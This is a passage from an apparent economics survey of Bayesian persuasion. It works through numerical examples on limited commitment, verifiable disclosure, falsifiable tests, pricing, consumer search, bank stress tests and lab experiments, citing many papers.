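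A sender who prepares for the worst may still withhold some information. In another of Dworczak and Pavan's examples, half of all defendants are innocent, a quarter are guilty of a misdemeanour and a quarter of a felony. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 2/3, and gives a convicted defendant the maximum sentence if a felony is at least as likely as a misdemeanour. Under the usual solution, the prosecutor pools all the guilty with half of the innocent, and 75 per cent of defendants get the maximum. The robust solution reveals who is innocent but pools the two guilty groups, so 50 per cent get the maximum. A hostile witness could still reveal which of the guilty committed a felony, but the prosecutor would then get the same payoff as under full disclosure.

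## When the sender cannot be held to the rule

Under the best rule in the running example, the sender says "refuse" for 40 per cent of offers, and each time he would rather say "accept". The receiver believes him only because she assumes he will keep to the rule he announced. If he might break it, how much he can still persuade her depends on what limits him instead: the chance that someone else will report honestly, a ban on outright lies, or what he would lose by cheating.

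### Talk alone

Suppose the sender can send any message without penalty and the receiver cannot check it. He then says "accept" whatever the offer is worth, whether 0.3 or 0.9, so she learns nothing from the message. Her posterior mean stays at 0.5 and she refuses, so the probability of acceptance falls from 60 per cent to zero.

A more elaborate set of messages would not help. Once the sender knows the state, he picks whichever message gives the best chance of acceptance, so all the messages he uses must give the same chance. If that chance were above zero, the receiver's mean would have to be at least 0.7 after every message, but the means must average 0.5, so the chance is zero.

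Economists call this case cheap talk. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, explain it with the same graph used for concavification. A committed sender can join two points on the graph of his payoff with a line of any slope, but a sender without commitment can use only horizontal lines, because with a sloping line he would prefer one message to the other.

### A report that the sender sometimes overrides

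Most real cases lie between these extremes. In Lipnowski and colleagues' model, the sender announces a reporting rule, and an institution such as a central bank carries it out. With probability χ, the institution follows the rule. Otherwise, the sender sees the state and chooses the message. The receiver can't tell which has happened.

In the running example, a sender who can override the report always says "accept". Overridden reports therefore add offers of every value to the accepted pool, and these fall short of 0.7 by 0.2 on average. Only the official report can make up the shortfall. The most surplus it can provide is 0.045, which it does by recommending exactly the offers worth 0.7 or more. Persuasion is possible only if

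0.045χ ≥ 0.2(1 − χ),

which means that χ must be at least 0.2/0.245, or about 0.816. Above that level, some surplus is left over, and the sender uses it on the offers just below 0.7, as in the basic problem. The official cutoff c then solves

χ[0.045 − (0.7 − c)²/2] = 0.2(1 − χ).

| Credibility χ | Official cutoff | Average offer the official report recommends | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
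| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.437 | 0.719 | 0.584 |
| 0.9 | 0.487 | 0.743 | 0.562 |
| 0.85 | 0.561 | 0.780 | 0.523 |
| 0.816 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.429 |
| Below 0.816 | None works | | 0 |

The less credible the institution, the more its official report has to reveal. At χ = 0.9, 10 per cent of all offers are accepted on an overridden report, and these average 0.5, so the offers that the official report recommends must average 0.743 for the whole pool to average 0.7. At χ = 0.816, the official report must recommend only offers that beat the receiver's outside option. If χ drops any further, even that is not enough, and acceptance falls from 43 per cent to zero.

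Lipnowski and colleagues call such a drop a collapse of trust. They prove that one occurs, for some prior and some level of credibility, in every problem where commitment benefits the sender. Collapses are rare near full credibility. In the running example, a sender with χ = 0.99 still gets 59.7 per cent of offers accepted. The exceptions are problems in which the receiver will take the sender's favourite action only after ruling out some state. If half of all offers are worth 0, half are worth 1 and r = 1, any chance of an overridden report cuts acceptance from 50 per cent to zero.

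In the courtroom example, the prosecutor's conviction rate stays at 60 per cent as χ falls to 4/7. Out of every 100 defendants, he needs 30 innocent ones to get the incriminating result, whether from the official investigation or from his interference. As χ falls, he offsets the extra interference by making the official investigation more accurate. At 4/7 the official investigation never incriminates an innocent defendant, and below that the judge acquits everyone. The sender in the running example starts to lose at a higher χ because his interference lets in the worst offers along with those just below 0.7.

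The receiver gets a more accurate report when credibility falls, but in these two examples she gains nothing from it, because the overridden reports cancel out the improvement. She can gain when she has more than two actions. In Lipnowski and colleagues' opening example, a head of state wants a firm to invest in an economy that is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm can invest 0, 1 or 2. Investing 1 earns it 3/4 in a good economy and loses 1/4 in a bad one, and investing 2 earns or loses 1. Under full credibility, the head of state's best report leaves the firm either 25 or 75 per cent sure that the economy is good. The firm then invests 1 or 2 respectively, an average of 1.5, and expects a profit of 1/4, the same as without a report.

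At χ = 2/3, the leader does best to commission a fully revealing report. The firm invests 2 after good news and nothing after bad news, and its expected profit rises to 1/3. The more accurate report helps the firm because, under full credibility, it still makes a small investment after bad news that it would sometimes regret. In the running example, by contrast, a receiver who hears "refuse" already knows all she needs to know.

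These figures describe the sender's best equilibrium. Another equilibrium always exists in which the receiver ignores every message. The figures also assume that the sender is equally likely to override the report in every state, which Lipnowski and colleagues relax in an extension. The sender's loss depends heavily on which states he can override. If he could override the report only for offers worth 0.4 or more, he would lose nothing, because the original rule already recommends those offers.

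### Messages that must be true

Suppose the sender can choose his message after seeing the state, but cannot lie. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025), a message is a set of states that must contain the true one. A seller whose offer is worth 0.5 can claim that it is worth at least 0.4, or between 0.3 and 0.9, but not that it is worth at least 0.6.

The rule in the running example still holds after this change. The sender claims "at least 0.4" whenever that is true, and the receiver accepts. A sender with an offer worth 0.3 can't make that claim. He could say "at least 0.3", but the receiver doesn't expect that message, so she is free to assume the worst state consistent with it, and she refuses. A sender with an offer worth 0.95 could prove its value but has no reason to, because the receiver already accepts.

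The classic result about honest disclosure does not apply here. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that a seller who can prove his product's quality will end up revealing it. The best sellers prove theirs to stand out, the next best do the same so that buyers don't mistake them for something worse, and so on. This reasoning only works if the buyer responds to every small improvement in her opinion, for example by buying slightly more. If she only accepts or refuses, the best sellers gain nothing extra by standing out.

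Titova and Zhang prove that the sender can reach his full-commitment payoff in equilibrium exactly when some best rule does not randomize the receiver's action in any state and gives the sender, in every state, at least what he would get by revealing that state. With two actions and a prior without atoms, such a rule always exists. Titova (2022) proved this case in an earlier paper with the same title.

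The prosecutor's rule fails because it requires him to release 40 of the 70 innocent defendants at random. Once he knows that a defendant is innocent, he prefers any truthful message that leads to a conviction. He would send such a message for all 70, and the judge would then stop convicting on it, so only the 30 guilty defendants are convicted. In the example with offers worth 0, 0.5 or 1, acceptance falls from 5/9 to 1/3, as it does for a sender who cannot randomize. Titova and Zhang show that here too the loss disappears as the probability of each single state shrinks.

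Kamenica and Gentzkow weaken commitment in a way that avoids this problem. Their sender publicly chooses a signal, sees its result in private, and then makes a truthful statement about it. The set of equilibrium outcomes is the same as with full commitment, whatever the preferences and the prior. The prosecutor in this version knows only whether the test returned g or i, not whether the defendant is guilty. If the result is i, he can't claim it was g, and the judge treats any evasive answer as an i. The test randomizes before he learns anything he might want to hide. The sender doesn't have to report everything, but he must still carry out the investigation he announced. Titova and Zhang drop that requirement too, but their sender may then be unable to achieve the commitment outcome when there are few states.

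With verifiable messages, the best rule is an equilibrium, but not the only one. In the running example, every cutoff between 0.4 and 0.7 gives an equilibrium, and acceptance falls from 60 to 30 per cent as the cutoff rises. A cutoff of 0.6 can persist because a receiver who expects to hear "at least 0.6" can take "at least 0.4" to mean that the offer is worth only 0.4.

The result also depends on the receiver having only two actions. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) studies a buyer who can buy nothing, a product, or the product with an add-on (the bundle). Quality is uniform on [0,1]. She buys the product alone if she expects quality of at least 0.5 but less than 0.75, and the bundle if she expects at least 0.75. The seller earns p on the product alone and 1 on the bundle.

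- At p = 0.5, the best rule sells the product alone when quality is between 5/16 and 11/16. A seller in that range can't do better by proving his quality, because 11/16 is below 0.75. The rule survives.
- At p = 0.6, the best rule extends that range to run from 11/64 to 53/64, or about 0.83. A seller with quality 0.8 would now rather prove it and sell the bundle, so the rule fails.

The damage in the second case is small. The seller's best equilibrium earns him 0.609, compared with 0.6125 under commitment.

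More of the rule can break down if the sender cares what the receiver thinks when she refuses. When the payoff was concave below the threshold, the best rule pooled mediocre offers with poor ones at a mean of 0.3. A sender with an offer worth 0.5 would prove it to raise her opinion from 0.3 to 0.5, and the rest of the refused pool would then unravel by the Grossman–Milgrom argument. The rule for the payoff m² does not unravel because it already reveals every refused offer.

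### More tests in private

A drug company may have to register one clinical trial and report its result, but be free to run others and withhold the bad results. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, cite a finding that only about 41 per cent of 4,209 trials legally required to report results to the US drug regulator did so within the one-year limit. In their model, the sender commits to a first experiment, whose result everyone sees. He can then run further experiments in secret, up to a number only he knows, and disclose only the results he likes.

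It matters more that the receiver doesn't know how many experiments the sender can run than that she can't see him run them. If she knew that he could run exactly three more, he could run three uninformative ones and show her all the results, which would prove that he was hiding nothing.

When the receiver doesn't know which tests the sender might have run, the answer depends on whether the best signal leaves her with a belief that the sender would like to improve. Dai and colleagues call a belief credible if revealing any state she still considers possible would not give the sender a higher payoff. Both of the judge's beliefs are credible, since the prosecutor would gain nothing from another test after either result. He can therefore still convict 60 per cent of defendants in some equilibrium, however uncertain the judge is about his tests. The basic threshold problem has the same structure,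 though the proof covers only finitely many states.

This no longer holds when the receiver also has a middle action. Suppose she takes an action worth 0 to the sender when she puts the probability of a good state below 1/3, one worth 2 between 1/3 and 2/3, and one worth 3 above that. If the prior is below 1/3, the best signal sometimes raises her belief to exactly 1/3. The sender would then like to run a conclusive test in secret and publish it only if the state is good, which would raise his payoff from 2 to 3 in that state and leave it unchanged otherwise. A receiver who suspects this lowers her belief whenever he publishes nothing. Dai and colleagues prove that if she thinks many different numbers of tests are reasonably likely, the sender's payoff in every equilibrium is below his commitment payoff by at least some fixed amount. He can still get close to his commitment payoff if she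 is nearly sure of the number.

Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They find that, under general conditions, a sender who cannot commit even to a first experiment still gets the full-commitment payoff. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to Arieli and Stewart's weaker definition of equilibrium, which lets the receiver disbelieve conclusive proof if she did not expect to see it. This can discourage the sender from looking for such proof. A rational receiver seems to have no reason to reject a proof she can check, so the pessimistic result seems the safer guide when there are more than two actions.

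Even a sender who keeps to the basic rule is not guaranteed the better outcome. If the number of secret tests has no upper limit, there is also an equilibrium in which he reveals everything at the outset, because the receiver always suspects that he is holding back one more bad result. In that equilibrium, the prosecutor wins 30 convictions in 100 rather than 60.

Escudé (2024), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, removes the public experiment. The sender privately chooses what to learn about a state that is either high or low, and the receiver sees neither his test nor its result. The messages he can send depend on what he has learned. If he can prove something good enough to improve on his payoff at the prior, then in every equilibrium he reveals all that he learns, and the receiver interprets each message in the way least favourable to him. He can then influence her only through his choice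 of what not to learn.

In the courtroom example, suppose the prosecutor can either stay silent or show a certificate that the probability of guilt is at least some level. Escudé's result gives the following conviction rates.

| Level that the certificate proves | What the prosecutor learns | Convictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Nothing | 0% |
| 0.5 | Guilt has probability 0 or 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.6 | Guilt has probability 0 or 0.6 | 50% |
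| 1 | Whether the defendant is guilty | 30% |

A certificate below the judge's threshold, such as one at 0.4, is worthless to the prosecutor, because she cannot trust him to run the usual investigation, which raises the probability of guilt to 0.5. If she convicted on the certificate, he would secretly run a looser investigation that reached only 0.4, and he would obtain the certificate for 75 defendants in 100 instead of 60. She foresees this and acquits. A certificate that matches her threshold exactly gives him everything that commitment would. The judge does best with the strictest certificate. Escudé proves that receivers in general do best when the sender can prove only that the state is certainly high, because the sender then has to find out the truth to have anything to show.

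### Tests that the tested party can fake

In many cases the sender is honest but the party being tested is not. For example, some carmakers fitted vehicles with "defeat devices" that cut emissions only under test conditions. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) study a party who wants approval and can spend resources to make the state look better than it is.

The basic rule fails when owners can make their offers look better than they are, because the average value of its pool exactly equals the receiver's threshold. Suppose that each offer in the running example has an owner who gains 1 if the receiver accepts, and that making an offer look better by 0.1 costs him 1. If a test recommends every offer that appears to be worth 0.4 or more, all the owners with offers between 0.3 and 0.4 have a reason to fake. If they all did, the pool would average 0.65, below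 the threshold of 0.7, and the receiver would refuse everything. Raising the cost of faking would reduce the number of owners who fake, but even a few would pull the average below 0.7.

The remedy is to raise the standard of the test and let some owners cheat. If the test requires an apparent value of 0.5, owners with offers between 0.4 and 0.5 pay to fake it, and those below 0.4 don't, because faking would cost them more than acceptance is worth. The receiver again accepts the offers above 0.4, which average 0.7. In the test results, 10 per cent of all offers cluster at exactly 0.5, and spending on faking averages 0.05 across all offers.

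Perez-Richet and Skreta apply this idea to a designer who acts for the receiver and wants her to accept only offers that are really worth 0.7 or more. Their best test sets a standard above 0.7 and approves offers below it just often enough that faking brings no net gain. Owners of offers between 0.7 and the standard are indifferent between faking and not, and in the solution they fake their results to meet the standard. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification and show that every optimal test relies on it.

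The table applies their formula to the running example. (It assumes that making an offer look worse costs a third as much as making it look better, which satisfies the conditions of their theorem.)

| Cost of faking per unit of value | Standard | Approval of offers worth 0.7 or more | Approval of offers below 0.7 | Receiver's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 100% | None | 0.045 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 100% | Above 0.6, rising to 25% | 0.0446 |
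| 1 | 1 | 60% | Above 0.4, rising to 30% | 0.0225 |
| 0 | No useful test | None | None | 0 |

If faking is expensive, the receiver gets the same gain as under full disclosure. As the cost falls, the standard rises until it reaches the top of the range, and the designer has to approve some bad offers to keep their owners from cheating. If the cost falls further, the designer also has to reject some good offers, because guaranteed approval would tempt even the owners of the worst offers to cheat. The sender's earlier cutoff of 0.4 reappears at this stage. Offers above it average 0.7, so approving all of them slightly more often brings the receiver nothing and would also let in offers below 0.4. When faking costs nothing, every owner can get any result he likes, and the test is no better than cheap talk.

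The tested party's payoff, net of the cost of faking, rises with that cost when it is low, falls over a middle range and rises again when it is high, so he does not always want faking to be easy. The test designer can do better if the receiver can see how much faking there was. The designer can then use a finer scale on which each result loses value as faking increases, including the one the cheat was trying to get. When faking is free, this is the only way to learn anything from a test.

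Commitment matters again when the tester examines someone repeatedly. Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, study an employer who can hire a worker, fire him or keep him on probation, and who cannot commit to what she will do later. A bad worker can put effort into imitating a good one, and the need to deter him limits how intensively she can test. Except at beliefs that stay the same when no news arrives, each of her tests can produce either passes, which lead to hiring, or failures, which lead to firing, but not both. She either gets the decision right after a wasteful delay or decides at once and risks a mistake. An employer who could commit would keep the test the same throughout probation, even when she was almost certain whether the worker was good.

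## When the reservation value depends on prices or rivals

So far the receiver's reservation value has been a fixed number that the sender takes as given. In a market, it usually depends on what sellers do. A shopper buys when she expects a product to be worth at least its price, which the seller chooses. If she can go to another shop, her reservation value also depends on what she expects to find there.

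### A seller who also sets the price

Suppose a buyer's value for a product is uniform on [0,1], and she gets nothing if she doesn't buy. Her reservation value is then the price, and the seller chooses both the price and what she learns about her value. If the product costs nothing to make, he should tell her nothing and charge 0.5. She expects a value of 0.5, so she always buys, and he earns 0.5. He can't earn more, because 0.5 is the product's average value to her. If she knew her value, his best price would still be 0.5, but she would buy only half the time and he would earn 0.25.

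Now suppose each unit costs 0.4 to make. If the seller says nothing, 40 per cent of his sales go to buyers who value the product at less than it costs to make. At a price p of at least 0.5, he can follow the basic rule with p as the threshold and sell with probability 2(1 − p). His profit, 2(1 − p)(p − 0.4), is highest at p = 0.7, where the cutoff is 0.4, as in the running example.

| Policy | Price | Probability of sale | Profit | Buyer's gain |
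|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| Pool above 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Pool above 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Pool above 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 |

Under the best policy, the buyer gets the product exactly when she values it at more than it costs to make. These trades create a total surplus of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The seller keeps all of it, so he has a reason to make only trades that create surplus. If someone else fixed the price at 0.6, he would sell to her even when her value was as low as 0.2, since he would make 0.2 on each sale.

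Lewis and Sappington (1994) studied this choice long before Bayesian persuasion, in *Supplying Information to Facilitate Price Discrimination*. Letting buyers learn their own tastes allows the seller to charge high-value buyers more, but informed buyers keep some of the gains. In a variety of settings, they find that he should give buyers either the best available information or none. In the example above, a seller limited to these two options would reveal nothing at unit costs below about 0.414 and everything above that. At a cost of 0.4 he would earn 0.10, a little over half of what he earns with the best rule. Saak (2008), in *The Value of Private Information in Monopoly*, comes closer to that rule. Under plausible conditions, the seller wants his paying customers to be well informed as a group but not about their individual tastes. In the example, buyers who hear "above 0.4" know that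 their value exceeds the cost, but not by how much.

In *How Information Design Shapes Optimal Selling Mechanisms*, Pham (2024) finds that when buyers already know something about their tastes, the seller's best policy depends on how much the new information matters. If that information can reverse the order of buyers' willingness to pay, the best policy is a menu that pairs different prices with different disclosure thresholds. If it matters only a little, one price and one threshold are enough.

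### Choosing the product range as well

In *Screening with Persuasion* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2025), the seller can offer several qualities at posted prices, and every buyer sees the same menu. A buyer with value v gets v × q from quality q. In Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen's classic version of this problem, buyers know their values and the seller may offer a continuous range of qualities. High-value buyers then keep some surplus because they could always buy a cheaper item.

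Bergemann and colleagues prove that when the seller also controls what buyers learn, his best menu is always finite. Suppose he pools a narrow band of values and sells everyone in it the same quality. That quality suits these buyers slightly less well, which costs him some profit. But he can now price the step up to that quality at the band's average value instead of its lowest value, and every buyer above the band pays for that step too. If the band is narrow enough, the gain exceeds the loss.

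When the seller controls what buyers learn about their values, the best menu often has one item. Bergemann and colleagues prove this for a class of cases including values uniform between 0 and 1 with a production cost of q²/2. In that example, the seller tells buyers only whether their value is above 1/3, and those above it buy a product of quality 2/3 for 0.444. The seller earns 0.148, compared with 0.083 from the best menu for fully informed buyers. The largest possible surplus is 0.167.

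A second item would reduce his profit. If he split the buyers at 2/3 and offered the lower group a quality of 1/6, the most profitable choice for that group, he would earn only 0.120, because he would have to leave each buyer in the upper group a surplus of 0.056 to keep them from buying the cheaper item.

Bergemann and colleagues also show that when the best menu has several items, the gaps in quality widen towards the top, as in AT&T's data packages of 3, 15 and 50 gigabytes. These results apply when buyers agree on which product is better but differ in how much they care about quality. If each buyer instead has her own favourite variety, the seller should reveal everything and charge one price, because a better match raises what she will pay. Bergemann and colleagues suggest film recommendations on streaming services as an example.

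### Getting the customer through the door

A seller with rivals must also persuade the consumer to visit. Au and Whitmeyer (2023), in *Attraction versus Persuasion*, study several firms with fixed prices. Each firm's product is worth 1 to the consumer with probability μ and 0 otherwise. Each firm publicly commits to a signal, such as the length of a free trial. The consumer pays a cost c to visit each firm and can return to it later for free.

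Martin Weitzman worked out the consumer's best search strategy in 1979. She gives each unvisited firm a reservation value z, at which she would be indifferent between keeping a product worth z and paying to visit the firm:

c = E[max(x − z, 0)],

where x is her posterior mean after the visit. She visits firms in descending order of z and stops when the best product she has found is worth at least as much as the next firm's z. More informative signals never lower z. If μ = 0.5 and c = 0.05, a firm that reveals everything has a z of 0.9, and one that reveals nothing has a z of 0.45.

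In an example with these numbers, the second of two firms reveals everything and the consumer favours the first when indifferent. If she always visited the first firm first, it would face an ordinary persuasion problem with a threshold of 0.9. Its best signal would produce means of 0 and 0.9, and it would make the sale 78 per cent of the time. But this signal's z is only 0.81, so if she can choose where to start, she visits the second firm first. The first firm then makes a sale only when the other product is bad, which is half the time. If the first firm instead reveals everything, she visits it first and buys from it 75 per cent of the time.

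Au and Whitmeyer prove that all firms reveal everything in equilibrium if μ is high enough or there are enough firms. With n identical firms that reveal everything, each makes the sale with probability 1/n, because the consumer always buys from someone. A firm that reveals less goes to the back of the queue. She reaches it only if all the others have bad products, and at best she then buys from it for certain. Full disclosure is therefore an equilibrium when

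(1 − μ)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1/n.

| Number of firms | Lowest μ for full disclosure |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.23 |

This condition does not depend on the search cost, provided the cost is below μ, because a firm that reveals less than its rivals is visited last at any such cost.

When μ is lower, firms choose their signals at random. If they all used the same partly informative signal, any one could reveal slightly more and be visited first, just as a shop can slightly undercut its rivals' prices. Au and Whitmeyer suggest that this may be why similar firms offer different free trials, such as the 7-, 14- and 30-day trials that antivirus companies offered when they wrote.

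If the consumer can't see firms' signals before she visits, a more informative trial can't attract her, so firms provide no useful information and she doesn't search. Firms also withhold some information if visits are free, so a small search cost can make her better off. In a follow-up, *Attraction Via Prices and Information* (2024), firms post prices as well as signals. They then reveal everything and randomize their prices instead.

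*Limits of Disclosure in Search Markets* (2025) has two kinds of consumer: casual ones, whom a firm can deter from searching further, and selective ones, for whom it has to compete. Firms pool values around the casual consumers' reservation value and may reveal the highest and lowest ones. They disclose least at intermediate search costs. When search costs are very low, the reservation value is close to the highest possible value, so there are few values above it to pool with lower ones. When search costs are very high, the reservation value is so low that a little pooling stops casual consumers from searching, and firms reveal most of the rest to win over selective ones.

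### Paying to be told to keep looking

Sometimes the sender wants the receiver to refuse. In *Persuaded Search*, Mekonnen, Murra-Anton and Pakzad-Hurson (2023) study a buyer who examines one product per period and can't judge its quality. The sender is a single information seller who offers to test each product for a fee. He earns money only while she keeps searching, and he can't commit to future fees or tests.

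Let quality be uniform on [0,1], and suppose the buyer values a payoff next period at 94 per cent of its value now. If she could see quality for free, she would hold out for at least 0.7, because searching again would be worth 0.94 × 0.745 = 0.7. Without information, she would take the first product, which is worth 0.5 on average, and her reservation value would be 0.94 × 0.5 = 0.47.

Mekonnen and colleagues prove that, if the seller offers the same contract every period, the buyer stops searching exactly when she would with free information. But the seller's fees take her entire gain, so she is no better off than with no information. The simplest test that does this passes products above 0.7 and fails the rest. A product that fails is worth 0.35 on average, less than the 0.47 she expects from continuing to search, so she keeps looking. The seller charges 0.084 per test, and she needs 3.3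 tests on average.

The test never produces a posterior mean between 0.47 and 0.7. If the buyer learned that a product was worth 0.6, she would take it, although continuing to search would create more surplus. The seller therefore pools such products with worse ones. Above 0.7, he can reveal as much or as little as he likes.

He could also discourage her from buying products above 0.7. If the test failed everything below 0.94, the failures would average 0.47 and she would still continue. He stops at 0.7 because he takes the whole surplus and wants it to be as large as possible, which is also why the seller with a unit cost of 0.4 didn't sell to buyers who valued the product below 0.4.

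Mekonnen and colleagues give pre-employment tests as an example. In data from an earlier study, the testing company had detailed scores but put low performers into what was effectively a "fail" group, whose members had a 0.08 per cent chance of being hired.

Free information from other sources can make the outcome less efficient. Suppose the buyer can see without a test whether a product is worth between 0.6 and 0.7. She takes any such product at once because it is worth more than 0.47, and no test would lead her to keep searching. Mekonnen and colleagues cite evidence that employers who combine tests with résumé screening hire less productive workers than employers who rely on tests alone.

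### Stress tests and banks that can refuse to sell

In the stress-test model of Goldstein and Leitner, a bank owns an asset that will pay θ, the bank's type, plus a random shock. The regulator learns θ, but nobody can foresee the shock. The bank gets an extra gain if it ends up with at least 1 in cash, perhaps because it can then repay a debt or avoid a run. Before the shock, it can sell the asset to investors, who pay its expected value given the regulator's published score. Selling for 1 or more therefore insures the bank against ending up with less than 1.

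If banks don't know their own types, they all accept a price of 1. When the average type is below 1, the regulator faces the knapsack problem with a threshold of 1, and his gain from including a weak bank is the probability that it would otherwise fall short.

If banks know their types, the strong ones have different reservation prices. Suppose that the shock is uniform between −1 and 1 and the extra gain is 1. A bank of type 1.6 that keeps its asset has an 80 per cent chance of the extra gain, so it expects a total of 2.4. It won't sell for less than 1.4, the price at which a sale that secures the gain gives it the same total. A bank of type 1.2 will sell for 1.

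| Type | Number of banks | Score | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 75 | A | 1.4 |
| 1.2 | 15 | B | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 15 | B | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 15 | A | 1.4 |

The banks average 1.3, above the critical level, but the regulator still has to disclose something. If he disclosed nothing, investors would offer at most 1.3 and the strongest banks would refuse. The others average only 0.8, so the market would collapse. With the scores in the table, the A banks average 1.4, the B banks average 1.0, and all of them sell.

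The weakest banks share a score with the strongest because this saves surplus. A bank of type 0.8 uses 0.2 of surplus in the group that sells at 1.0 and 0.6 in the group that sells at 1.4, three times as much. A bank of type 0.4 uses 0.6 and 1.0, only two-thirds more. The weaker bank should therefore go into the group that sells at 1.4. If the regulator put the 0.8 banks in that group first and used the remaining surplus in both groups for the 0.4 banks, four of the weakest banks would be left out.

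When there isn't enough surplus for every bank, the regulator may also rescue the weakest banks and leave out those in the middle. This happens if the strong banks' reservation prices are high enough. The weakest banks benefit most from a sale because they are the most likely to fall short. They also use more surplus, but this difference matters less when the sale price is high. At a price of 1, a bank of type 0.4 uses three times as much surplus as one of type 0.8, but at a price of 3 it uses only 18 per cent more.

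In the table, a bank of type 0.4 gets a higher price than one of type 0.8 or 1.2, so a better bank could gain by throwing away assets. Goldstein and Leitner therefore also solve the problem when stronger banks must end up at least as well off as weaker ones and the regulator can't randomize. The best rule then has two cutoffs. Banks below the lower one don't sell, those between the two sell at a common price, and those above the upper one sell for more. In the example, the 15 weakest banks don't sell.

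### When the price must equal the posterior mean

*Persuasion in Lemons Markets* (Di Giovan Paolo and Higueras, 2025) studies a similar problem in a general market where sellers know the quality of what they sell and better products cost more to supply. Buyers compete, so the price equals the average quality of the products sellers are willing to sell at that price. A message can raise buyers' expectations and still fail, because buyers also learn from who agrees to sell.

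In their example, low-quality products are worth 0 and cost 1/8 to supply, and high-quality ones are worth 1 and cost 1/2. Suppose there are 27 low-quality sellers and 9 high-quality ones, and a platform wants as many sales as possible. One signal puts 21 low and 3 high sellers in one group and 6 of each in another. Products in the first group are worth 1/8 on average, but high-quality sellers won't accept that price. Buyers realize that only low-quality products are left, so the price drops to 0 and no one in the group sells. Products in the second group are worth 1/2 on average, so all 12 sellers sell.

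The platform gains by revealing the three high-quality sellers in the first group, who then sell at a price of 1, bringing the number of sales to 15. Di Giovan Paolo and Higueras use this argument to show that the designer needs to consider only signals under which every group that trades does so at a price equal to its average quality. The platform does better still if it pools all nine high-quality sellers with nine low-quality ones, which gives 18 sales at a price of 1/2.

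When quality is continuous, the best signal depends on which products are inefficient, meaning they cost more to supply than they are worth to buyers. If the low-quality products are inefficient and the designer cares most about sales of better products, the best signal reveals the worst products, which don't sell. It pairs each remaining inefficient product with one efficient product, with worse ones matched to better partners, so that the pair's average quality equals the better product's cost. If the high-quality products are inefficient, the designer should reveal everything, because adding worse products to a group would only lower a price that high-quality sellers already consider too low.

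### Adding a payment

A sender who can't lower the receiver's reservation value may be able to pay her to accept. In Luo's *Paying and Persuading* (2025), a manager wants an employee to work on a project that suits the employee with probability 1/6. The manager gets 2.5 if the employee chooses that project and 0 if she chooses the alternative project. The employee gets 1 from a project that suits her and −2 from one that doesn't. She can also take an outside option, which gives her 0 and the manager −0.5.

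| Manager's policy | What the employee believes when choosing the project | Payment | Manager's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion alone | 2/3 chance of a fit | 0 | 0.625 |
| Payment alone | 1/6 chance of a fit | 2 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1/3 chance of a fit | 1 | 0.75 |

(Luo describes the second policy as full disclosure, but the payoff of 0.5 is for an employee who learns nothing. Under full disclosure, the manager would have to pay 3 whenever the project didn't fit, which isn't worth it, and would earn 0.417.)

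With both tools, the manager reveals a bad fit just often enough that, when she doesn't reveal one, the employee believes the fit is good with probability 1/3. At that belief the employee expects to gain nothing from the alternative, so the manager no longer has to outbid it. Raising the belief further would still reduce the payment, but only half as fast, and the employee would choose the project less often.

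The same method works for the running example. Suppose acceptance is worth g to the sender and he can add a payment to the offer. If an offer is worth ω, acceptance creates a joint gain of ω + g − 0.7, so he wants the receiver to accept every offer above 0.7 − g. He pools those offers, and if their average is below 0.7, he pays her the difference.

| Value of acceptance, g | Cutoff | Payment | Payoff | Persuasion alone | Payment alone |
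|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

When g is at most 0.3, the sender never pays, and the basic rule with a cutoff of 0.4 remains optimal. Getting one more offer accepted at the cutoff would require a payment of 0.3, which is at least as much as the acceptance is worth to him. When g is 0.7 or more, he reveals nothing and pays 0.2 every time. Between these values, he combines disclosure with payment. The original sender earned 1 from each acceptance, so he would reveal nothing if he could pay.

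If the sender and receiver meet twice, the sender can also reward the receiver by promising to tell her more the second time. Luo proves that the sender pays the receiver in the first period only if he has already promised to reveal everything in the second, and argues that Uber's loyalty programme for drivers follows this logic.

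## What laboratory experiments show

The basic rule works only if the sender adds bad states to the pool until the receiver is exactly indifferent, and the receiver then accepts even though she gains nothing. Economists have tested in the laboratory whether people do either. The main experiments use two states, like the courtroom example, and undergraduate subjects.

### Balls and envelopes

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) reports an experiment in which one ball is drawn from an urn holding one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 if she guesses the ball's colour correctly, and the sender earns $2 if the receiver guesses red. The prior probability of red is therefore 1/3, and the receiver's threshold for guessing red is 1/2. Without seeing the ball, the sender sets two sliders that fix how often each colour leads to the message "red",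 "blue" or a blank. The receiver sees the settings and states her guess for each message. Subjects play 25 paid rounds, each with a new random partner, and the analysis uses the last ten.

A committed sender does best by always sending "red" for a red ball and sending it half the time for a blue one. The two colours are then equally likely after "red", and the receiver guesses red in two-thirds of all rounds.

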